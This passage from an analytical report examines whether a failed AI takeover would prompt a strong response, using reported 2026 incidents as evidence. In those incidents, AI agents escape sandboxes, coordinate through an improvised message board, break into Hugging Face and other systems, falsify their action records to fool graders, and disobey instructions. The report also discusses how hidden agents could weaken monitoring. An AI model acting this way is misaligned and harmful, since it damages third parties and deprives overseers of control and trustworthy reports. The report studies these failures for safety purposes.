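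These cases also suggest that a response has to overcome opposition from those who would lose by it, a condition the framework does not list separately. The Three Mile Island accident reinforced a retreat from nuclear power that companies had already begun, and few people had much to lose from a ban on gain-of-function research. A halt in AI development would cost powerful companies a great deal, so it would probably need a clearer warning or a better-organised campaign.

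Because all these conditions must be met, h is lower than any one of them would suggest. Suppose a failed attempt has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of five independent conditions. It would meet all five only about 17 per cent of the time. If people could raise two of those chances to 90 per cent by preparing, the chance of meeting all five would rise to about 28 per cent. Real conditions are not independent, since a more frightening event will also attract more investigators, but the example shows why a dramatic failure might still change little.

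### Preparing before the shock

People cannot safely choose how frightening a warning shot will be, but they can decide in advance how to respond and make it easier to trace. Tracing it depends on records, but an AI company might keep a dangerous conversation only if its own software flagged it, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. The company might also prefer to hide its part in a disaster. Before anyone knows which company will be embarrassed, a government could require companies to keep better records and report serious incidents.

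Officials also need draft laws, technical standards and people who can explain them, because after a shock they tend to choose from proposals that already exist, as Congress did after Sputnik. The 2026 policy on pathogens is a hopeful example. It also prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which are microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Nobody has made one, and they have no connection with COVID. Some scientists think a ban is premature, but people who were already worried about mirror organisms were able to get a restriction into a policy prompted by other fears.

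A good proposal may still fail without organised support. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped the money during negotiations. One observer thought the funding's supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda but not enough to protect it from competing interests. Campaigners in other fields often expect a major reform to take six to ten years. The 2022 law that lets Medicare, the US health programme for older people, negotiate some drug prices followed an eight-year, $100 million campaign.

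The public also needs some preparation to act on a warning shot. The campaigner who imagined the hospital deaths quit her job in another field after first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, and within months she founded a group that calls for a pause in AI development. She already knew enough about language and computing to have a view on what a talking machine implied. Millions of other people saw ChatGPT converse and did not reach the same conclusion. She argues that people who understand the basic danger beforehand will not need an expert to tell them what a disaster means.

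Preparing for a warning shot also has risks. Campaigners who expect one to help their cause may be tempted to exaggerate ambiguous incidents, and the public may then distrust them when a serious one occurs. Some may even hope for a disaster. And a misaligned AI that knew of the plans might wait for a better chance, as in the earlier calculations.

That last risk is a weak reason not to prepare a response in advance. If a reform normally takes six to ten years, people who start work on it only after a failed takeover may face several more attempts before it becomes law.

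## What followed the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents got out of the environments where developers were training or testing them, and some broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Most were trying to finish a task or get a good score on a test, and none appears to have been trying to take over the world. They still escaped human direction for a while, so we can treat each incident as a small round, and people had several chances to respond.

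In the most serious incident, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together in July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

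### What OpenAI missed before July

In May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it posted a request in a shared service that agents used to download software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access.

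On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the service, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the team on call advised that the test could continue. Agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and launched a rebuilt version on 6 July.

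The rebuild erased the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents did not know about the board or see why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. They thought they had dealt with a security breach. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and in less than a day agents had built another board in the new service by a different method. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that had trained while the old board was in use, and repairing the flaws OpenAI found had not stopped the model from looking for new ones.

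Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on these warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### Five days in July

In the hacking test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of their tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

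About 1,200 agents found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test and believed a grader would check their records and fail them for cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that check instead of simply submitting the code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have had full marks on the first night.

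To do this, a few agents handed out assignments to hundreds of others and told them when to wait or stop. Some teams tried to replace impossible programs with easier ones, others to learn how the grader worked, and others to falsify the records of their own actions. They turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. From 11 July they took control of parts of the company's systems and copied private data. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this stage, and more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

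People did not stop most of the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack.

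OpenAI made the connection because of a separate alert on 19 July, by which time agents were taking over part of the company's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model. They had found digital keys and code that earlier agents left behind, and had used them to regain administrator control. A model can therefore help a later one without passing on any of its aims. The keys would still have worked even if OpenAI had deleted the first model on 13 July.

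### Why agents with little to lose took the greatest risks

Each agent could do only a limited amount of computing before its run ended, and the most useful experiments could ruin its chances on the test. For example, to learn how the grader worked, an agent had to set a kind of tripwire and then submit its answer. Submitting ended its run, so only other agents could use what the tripwire revealed. If the tripwire malfunctioned, the agent could fail its task.

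Coordinators therefore sent recruiters to find agents that had little computing left. Many agents also believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did, because the secret code already appeared in their records. One hesitant agent asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose, while the results of its experiment would save hundreds of others, and ended the message with "Please honor commit." The agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, then appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

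Agents with more to lose were harder to persuade. The agent that invented the tripwires planned an ambitious one but removed it minutes before submitting, because it judged that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its task. Another agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early only after deciding that its own chances were probably near zero.

This fits the earlier calculation about whether an AI should try now or wait, in which an AI with no future to protect has little reason to wait. That calculation didn't consider that a group can pass its risks to the members with the least to lose. In a more serious contest, models about to be retired might make the dangerous attempts while newer models behaved well. People who caught the old models might then conclude that the new ones were safe.

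The agents' sacrifices mean less than they might seem to, though. Most of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they gave up little. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents, which may be why it was so willing to help strangers. The cooperation was also patchy. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before carrying it out. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

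Even so, these agents formed a working group within hours, although they had separate tasks, no instructions to cooperate, and no channel from OpenAI for doing so. The coordination advantage Carlsmith describes depends on AIs being able to cooperate in this way.

### Break-ins at other developers

Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several other cases of agents getting into real systems, including some from other companies. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations because an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In May, one of Google's Gemini models escaped from a badly configured sandbox and entered three companies' systems using guessed or exposed passwords. In June, an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics.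 Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, according to OpenAI, the incidents involving the testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Not every case involved hacking. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form after being told not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). They had also used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

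More incidents followed the disclosure of the July attack. On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a well-known mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents, said they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

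Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to problems that did not exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of the episode, the agents looked for administrators' passwords and posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site.

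OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in text an AI reads. If so, training to correct one fault had helped to cause another, but the company said it was uncertain.

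We cannot calculate a yearly rate of attempts from these incidents. Many became public only because developers searched their old records after July. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A sudden run of disclosures can mean that agents are misbehaving more often, developers are looking harder, or both.

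### How far each response reached

The table shows how far the main responses went. None was decisive, although some reached well beyond the agents that had misbehaved.

| Response | How far it reached | Why it was not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents, 13 July | Instances | OpenAI's tests continue |
| OpenAI locks away the research model, late July | The model and others derived from it | OpenAI goes on to release GPT-6 Astra |
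| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The lineage, for two weeks | Training resumes |
| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | The lineage, for 11 days | Training resumes on 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | One model | GPT-6.2 Astra replaces it in November |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace, September | The industry, as an appeal | Nobody has to comply |
| Companies sign a White House accord, September | Six companies | It is voluntary |

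OpenAI acted most forcefully against the model that had led the attack. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the same family of research models and locked away the weights. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It also stopped training and using models derived from the one that led the attack. These measures went well beyond deleting the instances that took part in the attack, most of which had already finished running.

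Locking the model away also prevented researchers from experimenting on a model they had caught. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra calls the model a very useful scientific object and says that researchers should be able to test it under tighter security. OpenAI kept the weights, so researchers may still be able to test it.

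The pauses affected more of the lineage but did not last long. OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after the attack it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in research, then restored these activities one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying its largest planned training run would stay on hold for longer. The company presented this as a chance to strengthen security and monitoring, and noted that the pause "did not halt all research".

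OpenAI had published its plan for preventing another such incident less than four weeks before the escape of 20 September. After the escape, it again paused the training of its most capable models and moved the work into environments with no internet connection. It then sent teams of its own agents to attack the new defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, quoting OpenAI, that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

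This was a better response than the one in early July, because OpenAI looked for faults that no agent had yet exploited. But the response mainly made escape harder. It may also have changed what the models would do after escaping, but that depends on what retraining removes. OpenAI promised changes to training, such as penalising unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task and intervening when misbehaviour passes a set threshold.

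Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents in training and judge whether a developer's remedy would work. The August investigation did not cover either question.

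Few measures applied to more than one developer. In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development and more cooperation. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes his warning that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a lasting network of hijacked computers). Such an appeal is unusual from the head of a leading developer, since his company would also have to slow down, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

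On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies can break the accord without legal penalty, and it does not require them to stop training stronger models.

Compulsory measures had barely begun. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that those investigations began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, according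 to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such a law could cover every developer in the United States, though its effect would depend on what it required.

Cotra worries that political pressure could also produce bad measures. She noticed calls to stop testing models for hacking skills, which would leave developers knowing less about the same models. Some people in Washington asked her why OpenAI did not punish the model. She thinks punishment would be dangerous, because punishing agents for failing impossible tasks helped cause the problem.

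### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly run test

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers, but she was much more alarmed by what she found. In the typical case of cheating that the public knew about six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. She wrote that, compared with such cases, the July attack felt more than 50 per cent of the way to a full AI takeover.

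She argued, without giving a probability, that agents had become more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive, and that another jump of the same size could lead them to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She expected agents to be capable of this first step, though not necessarily of a takeover, within about six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and influence the training of its next models, while staff handed more and more work to systems the agents had corrupted. If governments and armies came to depend on those systems too, the agents might be able to take power.

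The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing systems.

Others see mainly a badly designed test and poor security. OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks, switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and let the agents share a service that gave them a way out. Some readers of Cotra's account wondered why the company had not disconnected the machines from the internet. The incidents at Anthropic and Google also involved badly configured test environments, and Trajectory Labs had told its agents never to stop. On this view, the remedy is better engineering. OpenAI's move to offline training suggests that much of the remedy was available all along, although the company says its new security work was expensive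 and delayed its research.

In July, before the full reports came out, Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

Later evidence contradicts the employee's claim that the agents did not know what they were doing, though the employee may be right about the caution. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Weak security explains how they got out, but not why more than nine in ten of those active on the board took part.

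OpenAI's best evidence for the milder view comes from experiments after the attack. It found that running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut the model's tendency to break into systems during the same test by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the agents had no fixed determination to break in. But such instructions may suppress a behaviour without removing it, and even a small remaining tendency matters when a developer runs many agents. A hundredfold reduction in the number of agents on the board would have left 12 instead of 1,200, and one agent was enough to start the board.

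The impossible tasks do not rule out misalignment either. OpenAI's models had also encountered broken tasks during training. One agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that both this kind of behaviour and cheating had become more common as training went on. Badly specified tasks had therefore helped produce a model that pursued scores in ways its developer would reject. OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

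The security-minded critics are right that most of these incidents were avoidable, and Cotra's "50 per cent" is an impression that nobody can check. But her main point still holds. The agents kept up a joint project for days, handed work on when their own runs were ending, and did things no single agent could have done. Those abilities would be just as useful to agents with a more dangerous aim.

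### How an AI seeking power would behave differently

The July agents wanted a good score on a test, which limits what we can infer from them about an AI that wants power. They seem to have cared very little about what people saw. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent made the records show a different command from the one they had run. But they did this to fool the automated grader, and they wrote out their plans in plain English, in reasoning that investigators later read.

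An AI seeking power would have to think about human investigators. The July agents were skilled enough to do something alarming but did not try to hide it from people, which is why Cotra says the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Later agents may pay more attention to people, for example because developers train them with more human feedback. Cotra adds that developers could encourage concealment by accident. If a company withdraws each model it catches misbehaving and tries a slightly different training method, it may eventually settle on one that produces a model whose faults do not show.

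The investigators had trouble following even agents that were not hiding from them. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that these assistants often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the assistants had misled them.

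The attack also came to light partly by luck, because the agents chose a target outside OpenAI and the target noticed. If the agents had looked for clues about the grader only inside OpenAI, the company might have treated the attack as another technical fault, as it had in early July.

A score-seeking agent also has different reasons to take risks than a power-seeking one. The July agents had nothing to gain or lose after the test, so we can infer little from their recklessness about whether an AI with long-term goals would attempt a takeover early or wait. They also moved on from Hugging Face when they found no useful clues there, whereas an AI seeking power would have had good reason to keep its access and avoid detection. These agents were not attempting a takeover, so we cannot use their behavior to estimate the chance that one would succeed.

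Inferences about human defences are safer, because the agents did not hide what they were doing, which made OpenAI's job easier. The company saw signs of the message board in May and June but still needed an outside victim and a separate alert to discover the attack. It would probably have done worse against agents that were hiding. It has since improved its monitoring, and the escape of 20 September drew a much faster response than the events of May and June.

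The year's events also give some evidence of how likely a decisive response is. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, yet the firmest measures applied to only one developer, and its pauses lasted days or weeks. This is discouraging, but the attack met only some of the conditions for an effective warning. It was sudden and everyone came to agree that AI had caused it, but it disrupted few people's lives. The Record reported that even the head of Hugging Face, the victim, believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Governments might do much more if an AI openly tried to seize power.

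People would first have to identify the cause of a disruption, and an episode in November suggests how confusing that could be. Technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and US air travel. The US homeland security secretary said on television that someone he knew in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence, although he himself was 98 per cent sure that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. In July people had taken several days to connect a real attack with the AI agents behind it, but by November some were ready to blame AI for faults it had probably not caused. Enough false alarms could make the next real attack harder to recognise.
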